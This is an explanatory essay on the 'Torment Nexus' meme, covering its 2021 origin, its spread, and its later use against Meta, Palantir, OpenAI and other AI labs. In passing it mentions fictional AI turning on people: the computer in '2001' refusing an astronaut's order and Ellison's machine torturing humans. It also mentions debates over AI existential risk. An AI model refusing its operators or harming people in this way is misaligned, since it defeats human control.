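# "Don't Create the Torment Nexus": the tweet and its use against AI companies

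## The tweet and how it spread

"Torment Nexus" is a mocking name for a real product that copies something a work of fiction presented as a warning. The comedy writer Alex Blechman invented the name on 8 November 2021, in a two-line joke on Twitter (now X) about a technology company and an imaginary science fiction novel. Within months, internet users were applying it to ticketing apps and game shows. Journalists then started using it too, and critics later used it for the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

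### The joke, its author and its moment

Blechman wrote the tweet as a short script for two speakers. A science fiction author says, "In my book I invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale." A tech company then announces, "At long last, we have created the Torment Nexus", and credits the idea to a "classic sci-fi novel" called *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

Most of the joke is in that title. Readers can miss the warning in a real cautionary tale because they enjoy the machines and pay little attention to what happens to the people who use them. Blechman removes that excuse by putting the warning on the cover as an order, which the company repeats in its own publicity without noticing. "At long last" implies years of work and a public impatient for the result, and "classic" shows that the company admires the book. Read literally, the joke is an accusation that the builder knew the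 story and missed its warning. Later uses of the phrase depart from this reading in various ways.

Blechman never explains what the Torment Nexus does. The name suggests suffering but otherwise sounds like a brand. Because he left it undefined, people could quote the tweet at anyone. If he had written about a killer robot, they would have quoted it at robot makers and few others.

Blechman was already familiar with the tweet's deadpan corporate style. IMDb's *Alexander Blechman* page credits him as a writer for the satirical news outlet The Onion, including 20 episodes of its television series *The Onion News Network* in 2011 and a mock history of the internet in 2012. He also has a story credit on the 2022 video game *Starship Troopers: Terran Command*, which probably explains why the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Torment Nexus* entry describes him as a game designer.

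The tweet's timing suggests that its target was Facebook, which had just renamed itself Meta. Mark Zuckerberg announced the new name on 28 October 2021 at the company's annual Connect conference, as Vanian reported in *Mark Zuckerberg is obsessed with the metaverse* (2021). The name reflected his commitment to the "metaverse", a shared virtual world that he called "the next chapter for the internet". The word comes from Neal Stephenson's 1992 science fiction novel *Snow Crash*, so one of the world's largest technology companies had named itself after a fictional invention. Know Your Meme's *Torment Nexus* entry, the fullest history of the phrase, puts the presentation two weeks before the tweet, but the gap was eleven days.

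Blechman's tweet doesn't name Meta or any other company, so the connection to Meta is an inference, though an easy one. Know Your Meme's June 2022 guide, *What Is 'Torment Nexus?'*, calls the tweet only "likely" a reference to Meta's plans.

### From a tweet to a stock reply

Know Your Meme reports that the tweet gained over 35,000 retweets and 120,800 likes in seven months, up to about June 2022. The site's other totals appear to date from the same weeks, so its figures cover only the first wave of the joke's popularity.

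Some of that popularity came from Reddit, where users reposted the tweet. On 22 November 2021 one of them put it on r/ABoringDystopia, a forum for everyday examples of dystopian life, under the heading "They thought it was an instruction manual". It received over 15,800 upvotes in seven months. A second repost, on r/Cyberpunk in January 2022, received over 10,300 in five months. The heading of the first repost adds a motive that Blechman had left out. The company in his tweet might merely be obtuse, but the heading implies that it read the novel looking for something to build.

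Blechman's joke lasted because people found they could use it as a reply. On 13 February 2022 a Twitter user named Thomas Portz posted a screenshot of the tweet in response to news about MoviePass, a subscription service for cinema tickets. MoviePass planned to show its customers advertisements and track their eyes by camera to make sure they watched. *Black Mirror*, the British anthology series about technology going wrong, had depicted a similar scheme in the episode "Fifteen Million Merits", whose characters are penalised for looking away from advertisements. Portz's reply drew more than 4,000 likes in four months, far fewer than the original tweet. He did not have to argue that eye-tracking was sinister, because the episode had already portrayed it that way, and readers could tell from the screenshot what kind of mistake MoviePass was making.

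The next large case came four months later, on 14 June 2022, when Netflix announced a reality show modelled on *Squid Game*, its South Korean drama about people who kill one another in children's games for an enormous cash prize. The drama satirised capitalism and exploitation. Several users immediately referred to the Torment Nexus, and one of their tweets gained 10,400 retweets and 60,000 likes in less than 24 hours, about half of what Blechman's tweet had gathered in seven months. Many of the people who responded so quickly must have already known the joke.

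Of the early examples, Netflix's is the closest match to Blechman's tweet, although the real contestants risked losing a prize and the fictional ones risked their lives. Netflix owned the cautionary tale, knew exactly what was in it and put its name on the copy. The finished programme, *Squid Game: The Challenge*, even simulated the shootings with ink-filled squibs that burst when a player went out. MoviePass is a weaker match. Its plan resembled a scene on television whether or not anyone at the company had watched the episode, but if nobody had, the company reached the same bad idea independently and missed no warning.

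Know Your Meme files the phrase beside another that was popular in the same period, "man-made horrors beyond your comprehension". The site traces this line to the inventor Nikola Tesla, who it says used it in September 1898 when asked about military uses for a radio-controlled model boat he was exhibiting. People post it under any invention they find frightening or grotesque, whereas a Torment Nexus has to have appeared first in a story that showed why it was a bad idea. The MoviePass plan would have counted as a man-made horror even without *Black Mirror*, but it needed the episode to count as a Torment Nexus. Users were never strict about this distinction, and Know Your Meme blurred it by subtitling its guide "The 'Man-Made Horrors' Trope Explained".

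### From the name of a device to a common noun

The tweet refers to a single Torment Nexus, with capital letters and a definite article, but people soon used the phrase more loosely. The sample sentences in the June 2022 guide include "are you sure we're not creating a Torment Nexus here?" and a remark about a company announcement with "major Torment Nexus vibes". The guide's writer made these up to show usage, evidently expecting readers to find them natural. In November 2022 a Twitter user responded to an article about a video game that kills players in real life when they die in the game with "the most torment nexus bullshit I have ever seen", using the phrase in lower case and almost as an adjective. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes that tweet in its dated quotations, directly after Blechman's.

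The dictionary next lists the headline of PC Gamer's *Modern tech is treading some serious Torment Nexus territory*, dated 11 January 2023. In the article, Katie Wickens, who had been following CES, the annual consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, expected to see "the birth of many a Torment Nexus" in the years ahead. She defined the term as covering "our growing concern that science fiction will continue to become science fact", with "money-hungry corporations" making earlier writers' fears real.

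This definition is much looser than the joke, because Wickens describes a public mood and Blechman described a blunder. The article pairs each product with a quotation from fiction. An app that lets bereaved people talk to an AI imitation of a dead relative goes with "Be Right Back", a *Black Mirror* episode about exactly that. A voice recorder two millimetres thick and shaped like a bank card goes with Orwell's *1984*, a reasonable comment on surveillance, although hidden microphones are older than the novel. For a robot vacuum cleaner whose pictures of a tester on the toilet ended up on Facebook, Wickens quotes Philip K. Dick and Isaac Asimov, while granting that Asimov may not have foreseen the problem. Wickens adds that much of the list is meant in jest, but it shows that by this point a product could earn the label by being unsettling and reminding someone of a book.

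Joke writers, meanwhile, returned to the device itself and imagined the people who work on it. In July 2023 Chris Gioran invented an engineer who offers detailed plans for a working Torment Nexus, meets objections to the whole idea, and complains that nobody will discuss the technical merits. A week later, on 28 July, Jim Ray published a longer parody on the social network Mastodon, narrated by an employee of the company. The Torment Nexus has launched, a gateway has opened, and an arch-demon has begun a foretold 10,000 years of suffering, so the narrator decides to "open up a bit" about working there. Seventeen more posts follow in the same tone of mature professional reflection. Readers discussed the parody that September in a thread on the community weblog MetaFilter, *I found it interesting and rewarding* (2023).

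Ray closely rewrote a long account of working at Twitter under Elon Musk that Esther Crawford, a former product manager there, had posted two days earlier, keeping some passages word for word. Several readers on MetaFilter missed this at first. The person who started the thread admitted to admiring certain lines as precise satire of Silicon Valley, then finding them in Crawford's original. Among them was her explanation that it was easy to say why she had stayed: "optimism, curiosity, personal growth and money". One commenter thought the borrowing spoiled the joke, while another thought it made the parody better.

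Ray's version changes the accusation from misreading a novel to ambition and the habit of judging work by whether it gets finished. Blechman's company does not seem to understand what it has made, but Ray's employee does, including the demon, and has stayed for ordinary career reasons. The moral of the parody is that "just shipping is so much more important than what you ship" ("to ship" is industry slang for releasing a product).

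Because people used the phrase in so many ways, definitions of it differed. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines a torment nexus as "a fictional dystopian invention" that "inspires or resembles" an unwelcome creation in the real world, so the term refers to the fictional invention. Most people, including Wickens, use it for the real product instead, which is more useful when discussing what a company has built. The dictionary's phrase "inspires or resembles" is sensible, though, because it covers MoviePass as well as Netflix and so doesn't require proof that the builder was inspired by the fiction.

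In August 2025, Dais Johnston of the entertainment site Inverse defined the phrase more concisely, as "shorthand for something that backfired in fiction being unironically replicated in reality". Johnston's article, *Mr. Beast Is Threatening To Make A Hunger Games-Inspired Reality Show*, covered a plan by the YouTube star Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, to put 26 people on an island with laser-tag guns and give a million dollars to the last one left. Donaldson said he aimed "to recreate Hunger Games in real life", referring to Suzanne Collins's story of a state that makes teenagers fight to the death to entertain the rich. He had already made *Beast Games*, which Johnston describes as a knock-off of *Squid Game*. Several *Beast Games* contestants had sued in September 2024, alleging sexual harassment and inadequate food and medical care.

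Donaldson's plan fits the formula well, since he named the story himself. Johnston's other examples fit less neatly. Palantir, the data-mining company that Peter Thiel co-founded, took its name from the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, one of which helps to corrupt the wizard Saruman. It is an odd name for a surveillance business, but the company borrowed only the word and built ordinary software. George R. R. Martin's part in an attempt to clone direwolves fits even less well, because the direwolves in his novels are mostly loyal protectors of the children who raise them, and it is hard to say what warning anyone ignored. Johnston then adds "everything Elon Musk does". By 2025, it seems, a writer could call something a Torment Nexus without being able to name a book that warned against building it.

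## What the joke claims about science fiction, and whether it is true

A phrase that covers "everything Elon Musk does" no longer makes a claim that anyone could check. Blechman's tweet does make one. On the literal reading his company commits a particular mistake, and a real company has committed the same mistake only if five things are true:

1. A story presents some technology as harmful.
2. The builder knows the story.
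3. The builder makes the harmful thing itself, and not just something that shares its name.
4. The builder misses the warning.
5. The warning was sound.

The joke depends on the last of these, although it is never stated in the tweet. If the imaginary novelist had been wrong about the Torment Nexus, the company would have been right to ignore the book.

Charles Stross, a British science fiction novelist, has made the joke's accusation in earnest. In a talk at a Stuttgart conference in November 2023, he offered "a heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs, as Werdmuller (2023) recorded in a post named after the talk, *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*. In a passage that Willison (2023) excerpted, Stross said that rich men had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s, in which hackers scrape a living among giant corporations, and "mistook a dystopia for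 a road map". He repeated the argument that December in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction…*, where he called Blechman's tweet "a worryingly accurate summary" of Silicon Valley.

### The metaverse and *Snow Crash*

Facebook's change of name to Meta, the tweet's likely target, is the natural first test of the joke's claim. Zuckerberg presumably knew *Snow Crash*, since the name comes from it. But by 2021 people throughout the games industry were talking about a "metaverse", and some of them had surely never read the novel.

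It is less clear whether the novel presents the Metaverse as harmful, because critics disagree about where the harm lies. The science journalist and novelist Annalee Newitz, in *How not to misread science fiction*, describes Stephenson's Metaverse as "a hostile corporate space" that unleashes a mind virus that makes people's brains crash like computers. Ali Rıza Taşkale, a social scientist at Roskilde University in Denmark, finds the horror outside the virtual world. In Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), he points out that the novel's federal government has disintegrated, corporate franchises run daily life and the Mafia delivers the pizza. The hero is one of the deliverymen, and the Metaverse is the only place where he has any dignity.

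Both descriptions are fair to the book, but they imply different warnings. A reader who finishes *Snow Crash* wanting to visit the Metaverse has missed the warning in Newitz's description but may have understood the one in Taşkale's. Taşkale adds that Stephenson meant the novel as a caution about where platform capitalism leads. If so, that caution did not stop him from co-founding a company, Lamina1, in 2022 to build the underlying technology for an open metaverse.

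The weakest part of the case is the claim that Meta built the harmful thing from the novel. Stross puts Zuckerberg's spending on the metaverse at $10 billion, but the money went into headsets and virtual meeting places, which don't damage users' brains as the novel's virus does. Taşkale compares the novel to the platform economy, in which corporations provide essential services and escape democratic accountability. That is a serious complaint about Facebook, but it applied equally in the months before Zuckerberg mentioned a metaverse, so the problem can't have come from his copying the novel.

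Taşkale's essay briefly mentions a better match. In September 1988 John Walker, a software developer, wrote an internal paper at the design-software company Autodesk proposing a "cyberpunk initiative" to build a doorway into cyberspace within twelve months. The word "cyberspace" came from William Gibson, and in his 1984 novel *Neuromancer* corporations own the place and use up the hackers who work in it. Walker took the genre's name and its central invention, and gave the project the motto "Reality isn't enough any more". Few real companies have come so close to the imaginary one in Blechman's joke. Even this match is imperfect, though, because Gibson made corporate ownership of the network frightening, and a doorway into the network could have served any owner.

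### Palantir and the seeing-stones

Whoever named the company Palantir must have known about Tolkien, because the word is his name for a seeing stone. Newitz says the stones drive their users to evil and madness, and Taşkale calls them "devices of corruption". Saruman's stone puts him in contact with the Dark Lord Sauron. Denethor, the ruler of Gondor, looks into another, loses his mind and kills himself.

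In *The Lord of the Rings*, Tolkien warns about who else controls the seeing stones and chooses what they show, but he does not suggest that nobody should ever use them. The kings of Gondor used them safely for centuries to keep watch over their realm, and the danger began when Sauron captured one. Aragorn, the rightful king, later wrests Saruman's stone from Sauron's control and sees an attack coming in time to stop it. Denethor's stone never shows him anything false, but Sauron steers him towards the sights most likely to make him despair. A company selling data analysis might well heed Tolkien's warning about who controls what people see.

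Tolkien's stones ruin the people who look into them, whereas Palantir's critics are worried about the people being watched. Newitz cites the Israeli military's use of the company's products to strike targets in Gaza, and a contract to build the US government a system for tracking the movements of certain migrants. Critics can still connect their objections to Tolkien through the theme of the whole book. Roux (2026), in *How Silicon Valley misreads JRR Tolkien's 'The Lord of the Rings'*, finds a deep suspicion of power throughout Tolkien's work, and a firm that helps governments watch populations conflicts with that theme. But the objections would be just as strong if the company had a different name.

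Taşkale's fair answer is that the name helps sell the product by making "invasive tracking" sound like "mystical insight". He makes a similar point about Tesla's Cybertruck, for which Musk promised investors something like "cyberpunk *Blade Runner*". In both cases, though, the fiction supplied a name or a look. To separate this kind of borrowing from real influence, we can imagine that the book never existed. Without Tolkien, Palantir's software would be on sale under another name. Without *Snow Crash*, Facebook, which had owned the headset maker Oculus since 2014, would probably still have gone into virtual reality. Without *Neuromancer*, Walker's initiative would at least have looked very different.

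Critics are cautious about saying that science fiction causes what the industry builds. In 2025 Taşkale, in *How Silicon Valley Billionaires Use Sci-Fi to Rule*, wrote that the industry's elite were using science fiction "as a blueprint to reshape society". In the Aeon essay a year later, he denies that it "precedes or causes these projects" and calls it part of the scaffolding that makes certain ambitions thinkable. But he still wavers, writing that Silicon Valley built an open internet first and "converged" on Gibson's corporate dystopia afterwards, then concluding that it turned Gibson's warning into "a product roadmap". A company can arrive at a dystopia by pursuing profit, without using fiction as a guide. Rubin (2026), in *The Looting of Science Fiction*, chose the passage about Gibson when recommending the essay to readers of Longreads.

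### Missing a warning and ignoring one

Taşkale mainly objects to selective reading. Musk told Pentagon leaders in January 2026 that he wanted "to make *Star Trek* real", but he took the big spaceships and left out the society that had abolished money. Bezos likes the orbital colonies in Gerard O'Neill's *The High Frontier* (1976) but drops O'Neill's democratic government of them. These are persuasive examples of selective reading, but the company in Blechman's tweet makes a different mistake, which is to miss a warning. *Star Trek* and O'Neill's book are hopeful, and Musk and Bezos left out their utopian politics. Selecting also usually means having seen what one leaves out. Taşkale ends by calling the practice "a political tactic", which implies that Musk and Bezos understand what they read much better than the company in the tweet does.

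Stross's talk has the same ambiguity. *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) reproduces an extract in which he accuses very rich people of trying to manipulate investment markets with "half-remembered fictions they read in their teens". They may honestly have forgotten the moral of a novel they only half remember, or they may remember it and leave it out of the pitch to manipulate investors.

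One of the directors of *The Matrix* described misreadings like Musk's as a way for fascists to take over other people's messages. Alex Cranz, in AV Club's *Tech billionaires aren't juvenile science-fiction nerds, they just can't read* (September 2026), replies that this gives Musk too much credit for cleverness, and prefers the simpler explanation in the title. When Nautilus interviewed six science fiction authors, the fantasy novelist N. K. Jemisin doubted that the billionaires were influenced by the genre at all. She said they claim to be because "they think it makes them seem smart".

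Nobody in this argument has evidence of what Zuckerberg or Thiel thought while reading. Taşkale notes that Zuckerberg's presentation did not engage with the dark side of *Snow Crash*, but Zuckerberg would have given the same presentation whether he had missed the book's warning or noticed it and disagreed. The historian Jill Lepore complains in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* that tech leaders want Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, with their rockets and robots, and have never read Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Ted Chiang. If she is right, tech leaders cannot have misunderstood some of the warnings, because they never read them.

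### How many of the books were warnings?

Noah Smith, an economics writer, raised a more basic objection in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*. He accepted that people do misread cautionary tales. Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* about the excesses of bond trading in the 1980s, and many fans asked him how to become bond traders. But Smith found hardly any Torment Nexuses among the projects Stross had listed in Scientific American.

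Stross lists Musk's Mars colony, Bezos's orbital habitats, Zuckerberg's metaverse, and Thiel's funding of AI, life extension and "seasteading" (building floating settlements beyond the reach of governments). Smith replies that space settlement appears mostly in hopeful fiction, such as Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, and that authors usually treat longer lives as a good thing that brings some problems. He grants that *Snow Crash* makes fun of seasteading. He also counts virtual reality among the positive portrayals, but this is his least convincing example because Gibson and Stephenson both put it in worlds where few readers would choose to live. He is still right about most of the list. Bezos's habitats come from *The High Frontier*, which was a proposal by the physicist O'Neill, not a novel.

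Newitz describes both a "Torment Nexus Problem", in which people admire the technology and overlook the point of the story, and a "Blueprint Problem", the belief that science fiction provides an exact model of what is coming and that copying it will produce a glorious future. The second label fits these projects better. People with a Blueprint Problem may have understood their favourite novel completely, but they mistake it for a plan. Newitz traces to this belief the preference of early space programmes for astronauts over robotic probes, and also most of the hype around AI, because a century of stories about artificial servants and savants has made such machines feel inevitable.

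The reading habits of AI executives fit this description well. Boucher and McAvan's *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* identifies Iain M. Banks as the author who influenced them most. In his Culture novels, vast and mostly benevolent artificial Minds look after a society without money or compulsory work. Musk calls himself a utopian anarchist of Banks's kind, Bezos names Banks as a favourite, and Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his book club. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning the future after AI matches people in all mental abilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy". The link to OpenAI's Sam Altman is weaker, since it rests largely on commentators' comparisons.

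These people say they are trying to build something out of a utopia, so the joke's first premise, that the source is a cautionary tale, fails for the Culture novels. The novels are still an odd choice. Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, and Boucher and McAvan find the novels more ambivalent than their admirers suggest. The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, that does terrible things for good ends, and its citizens have largely handed government over to the Minds. A reader who looked for a warning could find one there, but the series as a whole is not a cautionary tale.

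Smith also objects that Stross makes two contradictory accusations. Much of Stross's Scientific American article traces bad politics within the genre from Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing Stories* in 1926 and promoted capitalist success and faith in technical fixes, to John W. Campbell, an influential magazine editor whom Stross calls racist and sexist. If billionaires absorbed their outlook from Gernsback and Campbell, Smith says, they understood those men exactly. He also doubts that the stories changed anyone's mind, and suspects that right-wing readers choose books that match their existing views.

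Stross's two charges contradict each other if they concern the same book, since a reader cannot both miss its message and absorb it. They are compatible if he means different books, and his talk suggests a connection between them when it blames "an uncritical reading of the bad science fiction of decades past". An uncritical reader might ignore the satire in *Snow Crash* and accept the politics of a 1940s space adventure without question. But this is a general complaint about how people read, and only the *Snow Crash* example is relevant to the Torment Nexus.

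### The writers' share of the blame

The science fiction author in the tweet is blameless because the book was a clear warning that someone else ignored. But real writers sometimes share the blame, because many want even a dreadful invention to sound exciting.

Stross admitted in Stuttgart that writers tell stories about the Torment Nexus "because it's a cool setting for a noir detective story". He apparently didn't notice that this undermines the joke. If so, the author either didn't write a cautionary tale or wrote one that also made the Torment Nexus very appealing. *Snow Crash*, for example, gives its hero a sword and a famous avatar, and readers understandably find that attractive.

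But readers can also miss a plain warning. Cory Doctorow told Nautilus that his first novel was about how horrific it would be to run an economy on reputation, and that many readers have written to say they were excited by the book and were going to build the technology. This is the best first-hand evidence for the literal reading, because Doctorow knows what he intended and his readers told him what they planned to do.

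The British fantasy writer China Miéville defends the genre on other grounds. *China Miéville says we shouldn't blame science fiction for its bad readers* (Werdmuller, 2025) reports that he told the news site TechCrunch that science fiction is never really about the future, "it's always about now", and that the genre is not responsible for rich men who would rather settle Mars than sort out the world. Doctorow agrees that the stories are allegories, and compares building cyberspace to mounting an expedition to Plato's cave. This defense clears the writers but weakens the joke, because if *Neuromancer* is about the 1980s, it contains no forecast about virtual reality for a company to ignore.

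### Whether a plot is evidence

Even a warning that everyone understood could be mistaken, because stories are a poor guide to which technologies are dangerous. Fiction "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving", as the novelist Lois McMaster Bujold put it in Nautilus. A novel in which a company opens a virtual world and nothing goes wrong would not sell. Writers therefore have reason to imagine disasters for safe and dangerous inventions alike.

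Some made-up numbers show how little a reader can learn from this. Suppose 95% of dangerous inventions would go horribly wrong in a novel, and so would 90% of harmless ones. A reader who thinks a new device has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and then hears that it goes horribly wrong in a novel, should raise that estimate to just over 51%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2007 essay that people should not treat fiction as evidence to generalize from. When he raised those dangers, people kept responding with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films recorded something that had happened. But an author chooses every event in a story, so none of them counts as an observation. Stross concedes that in his profession "any foresight is strictly coincidental", so on this view a company that disregards a novelist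 is not disregarding an expert.

A story can put an argument into a memorable form. An essay in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, claims that the genre lets people "fight our moral battles in advance", and gives examples of phrases that now stand in for whole arguments, such as "open the pod bay doors", from the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* where a computer refuses an astronaut's order. Readers can check such arguments against the world. Nothing outside *Snow Crash* supports its mind virus, but anyone can compare its suspicion of corporations that govern with the conduct of real ones. Doctorow thinks cyberpunk was at its best when it was about whom a gadget works for and whom it is used against, and warnings of that sort are the easiest to test.

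### Warnings that worked

The novelist David Brin has a higher opinion of the genre's usefulness. He uses the term "self-preventing prophecy" for a warning that frightens people into changing course, so that the disaster never arrives. In Nautilus he credits *Dr. Strangelove*, *Fail-Safe*, *On the Beach* and *WarGames* with provoking changes that helped prevent an accidental war, and says retired military officers have testified to this.

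If Brin is right, the examples people call the Torment Nexus are a biased sample. People apply the phrase to things that exist, so they count the warnings that failed and none that succeeded. However many examples they collect, they can't tell how often builders ignore fiction. The critic Jake Casella Brookins takes the opposite view to Brin. In an essay that Subramanian and Hartland discussed in *Critical Friends Episode 10*, a Strange Horizons podcast, he says that science fiction's supposed power to prevent a future by predicting it "has consistently proven false". "Consistently" is too strong, because prevented disasters are hard to count. But that difficulty also weakens Brin's case, since most of the horrors in fiction would never have happened anyway, and he admits that the public knows little about the ones he thinks the military averted.

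His examples also differ from Blechman's because the danger already existed. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when *Dr. Strangelove* came out in 1964. At most, the films persuaded officers to handle those weapons more carefully, and the officers had good reason to listen because they and their families could have died in an accident.

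## How the joke came to be aimed at AI companies

People first used Blechman's tweet against a ticketing app and a game show, although novelists and film-makers had been warning about thinking machines for decades before he wrote it. Critics began using it against AI in late 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some make Blechman's original charge, that AI companies are copying a product from a dystopian story. Others say the companies serve a bad ideology or are knowingly building something dangerous.

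Tyler Austin Harper, a professor who studies science fiction, was among the first to apply the joke to AI, citing Blechman's tweet in an online thread. He argued that science fiction does no political good but inspires new technologies, most of them harmful, such as the internet, mobile phones and weapons of war. He considered AI the worst, a technology "primed to be the most disruptive, damaging, racist, immiserating, and potentially apocalyptic" of the century. Noahpinion responded to both Harper's thread and Stross's December 2023 article.

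In Smith's account of the thread, Harper was criticizing AI in general, not a particular lab or novel. Smith replied that fiction is full of likeable machines, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, and that people working on AI want to build those and avoid anything like the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which tortures the last five people on Earth. If Smith is right, AI developers have noticed the warnings, and Blechman's joke doesn't describe them. Smith added that AI might only save people some time at work, a guess that now looks far too modest. His own candidate for a Torment Nexus was smartphones combined with social media.

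Harper also attacked people who worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. Smith found this strange because Harper had just called AI potentially apocalyptic. Stross was more consistent, since he treated the fear as a product of fiction. In the extract from his Stuttgart talk in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future*, he traces the "whole panicky agenda" of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to stories by entertainers like himself.

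### OpenAI's voice and *Her*

The clearest case of an AI company copying a story came on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a lifelike spoken conversation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted a single word, "her". He meant Spike Jonze's 2013 film, in which a lonely man falls in love with a virtual assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2024) reports that Altman had named *Her* as his favourite science fiction film the year before.

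The technology journalist Kevin Roose begged companies "building stuff modeled on 'Her' to finish the movie", because it "does not end well". The Daily Dot collected his tweet with other reactions to the launch. Roose also wrote a column, reprinted in The Star as *AI’s ‘Her’ era has arrived* (2024), in which he summarized the film's plot and then remarked that the summary could also describe OpenAI's event. He didn't use the phrase "Torment Nexus", but he made the same complaint as Blechman, that the builder loved the story and ignored how it ended.

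It is debatable whether *Her* is a cautionary tale. TIME's *OpenAI*, a profile of the company, noted that some viewers regard it as a dystopia about the emptiness of loving a machine. Near the end, Samantha admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them, and soon afterwards she and all the other assistants leave. But Theodore ends the film less withdrawn than he began it, having written an honest letter to his former wife and with a friend beside him, so a viewer could finish the film and still want an assistant like Samantha.

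Altman certainly knew the story, but no one can show the same of MoviePass. We can't tell from his enthusiasm whether he missed the unhappy part or thought OpenAI could avoid it. Some users did become attached to a chatbot, as in the film. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, they mourned it as a lost companion, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

The argument about the ending quickly gave way to one about the voice. Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system, and that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded it, but agreed to pause it, as Fortune (2024) reported. Johansson's grievance was about consent, and would have been just as strong if *Her* had been a cheerful film. Some developers complained that Sky was gone, so Sky, at least, had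 the impatient public that Blechman's "at long last" implies.

### From a misread book to a bad ideology

Other critics focus less on which story a company has copied than on what its leaders believe. One is Emma Fraser, a geographer at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote "Speculative geographies" (2024) with four colleagues for the journal *Dialogues in Human Geography*. The piece connects the Torment Nexus with longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Fraser says that rich technologists invest in virtual worlds from science fiction, use up more and more resources in the process, and buy themselves "bolt holes for a future apocalypse", while everyone else is left with a ruined climate and a virtual reality headset. Her example is virtual reality, so her criticism applies to AI companies indirectly at most.

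In February 2026, Boucher and McAvan directed the charge at the AI labs, quoting Blechman's joke by way of Stross and discussing Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei by name. Their explanation relies on TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres say these movements share a hope of using advanced technology to remake humanity and fill space with its descendants.

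Boucher and McAvan think AI executives like the ruthless secret service in Banks's Culture novels because its example gives them an excuse to accept social upheaval now for the sake of leisure and abundance later. This is a different charge from misreading a warning. Boucher and McAvan even deny that Silicon Valley's leaders are trying to turn fiction into fact, although the joke they quote on their second page accuses a company of doing so. They think the novels provide ready-made images for an ideology that the whole industry already holds.

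The ideology is alarming mainly because of its arithmetic. Boucher and McAvan cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread through space could contain 10⁵⁸ digital lives. Compared with that number, almost anything that happens to the eight billion people alive today looks small. For example, a 2021 paper by two longtermist philosophers valued each $1,000 spent on AI safety as highly as saving a trillion people, as Torres recalls it in an interview with Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*.

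But the money in that example goes to AI safety. Anyone who believes the future is worth 10⁵⁸ lives should think losing it is the worst thing that could happen, and so has an overwhelming reason to be careful with a technology that might cause human extinction. People can use the arithmetic to excuse neglect of the poor, as Torres complains, but they can't use it by itself to excuse recklessness with AI. The label is also too broad to explain why a company builds AI, because it covers people on opposite sides. Boucher and McAvan's account of singularitarianism, the belief that self-improving AI will soon transform the world, has the inventor Ray Kurzweil as its leading enthusiast and Yudkowsky as its leading opponent.

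Torres nevertheless makes the most direct accusation against named labs. They tell Midlane that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI all came directly out of the TESCREAL movement, and that its utopian ideas are half of the explanation for what the industry does, with capitalism the other half. Torres doesn't use Blechman's phrase in the interview, and this account doesn't depend on the founders having read any novels.

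Sohrab Ahmari, the US editor of the magazine UnHerd, puts nearly all the blame on the capitalist half. He explained the joke to a Catholic audience at Villanova University on 29 September 2025, in a lecture that Commonweal published that December. He said that for any fictional dystopia, "some Silicon Valley firm is working feverishly to turn a profit" from it, but he didn't name a firm. He had an economic dystopia in mind, and expects AI to destroy jobs gradually but permanently for vast numbers of people while a handful of corporations keep the gains.

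Ahmari uses "Torment Nexus" to mean a state of society, and he thinks the same machines could instead lead to "a new world of broadly shared abundance". He welcomes the automation of drudgery, provided that the proceeds pay for training and for the care of children and the old. He also wants stronger unions, and AI ethics boards that include organised labour and the churches as well as technologists. Unlike the novelist in Blechman's tweet, who wanted nobody to build the Torment Nexus, Ahmari would allow the technology under a collective agreement.

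He also says that technology corporations won't yield to moral appeals unless other organisations can put pressure on them. If he is right, a chief executive who understood every novel perfectly would still automate whatever was cheapest to automate. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical and shook hands with Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah at the Vatican. Ahmari (2026) again looked beyond AI companies, arguing that the document was only incidentally about AI.

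### Building it on purpose

Martin Paul Eve, a British literary scholar, cites the Torment Nexus in his 2024 book *Theses on the Metaphors of Digital-Textual History* but makes a different accusation. He writes that a philosophy common in Silicon Valley "apparently knows of the danger of AI overreach", while the region's corporations "pursue the apocalyptic endgame that they say they wish to avoid".

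The company in Blechman's tweet is funny because it has missed the first word of the title, *Don't*. The companies in Eve's passage understand the warning and repeat it themselves. In this amended reading of the joke, the builder accepts the warning and builds anyway. This is a more serious charge, because explaining the book could correct a company that misunderstood it but wouldn't help with one that already agrees. The amended reading also doesn't require a novel, since the warning might have come from a novelist, a scientist or the company's own staff.

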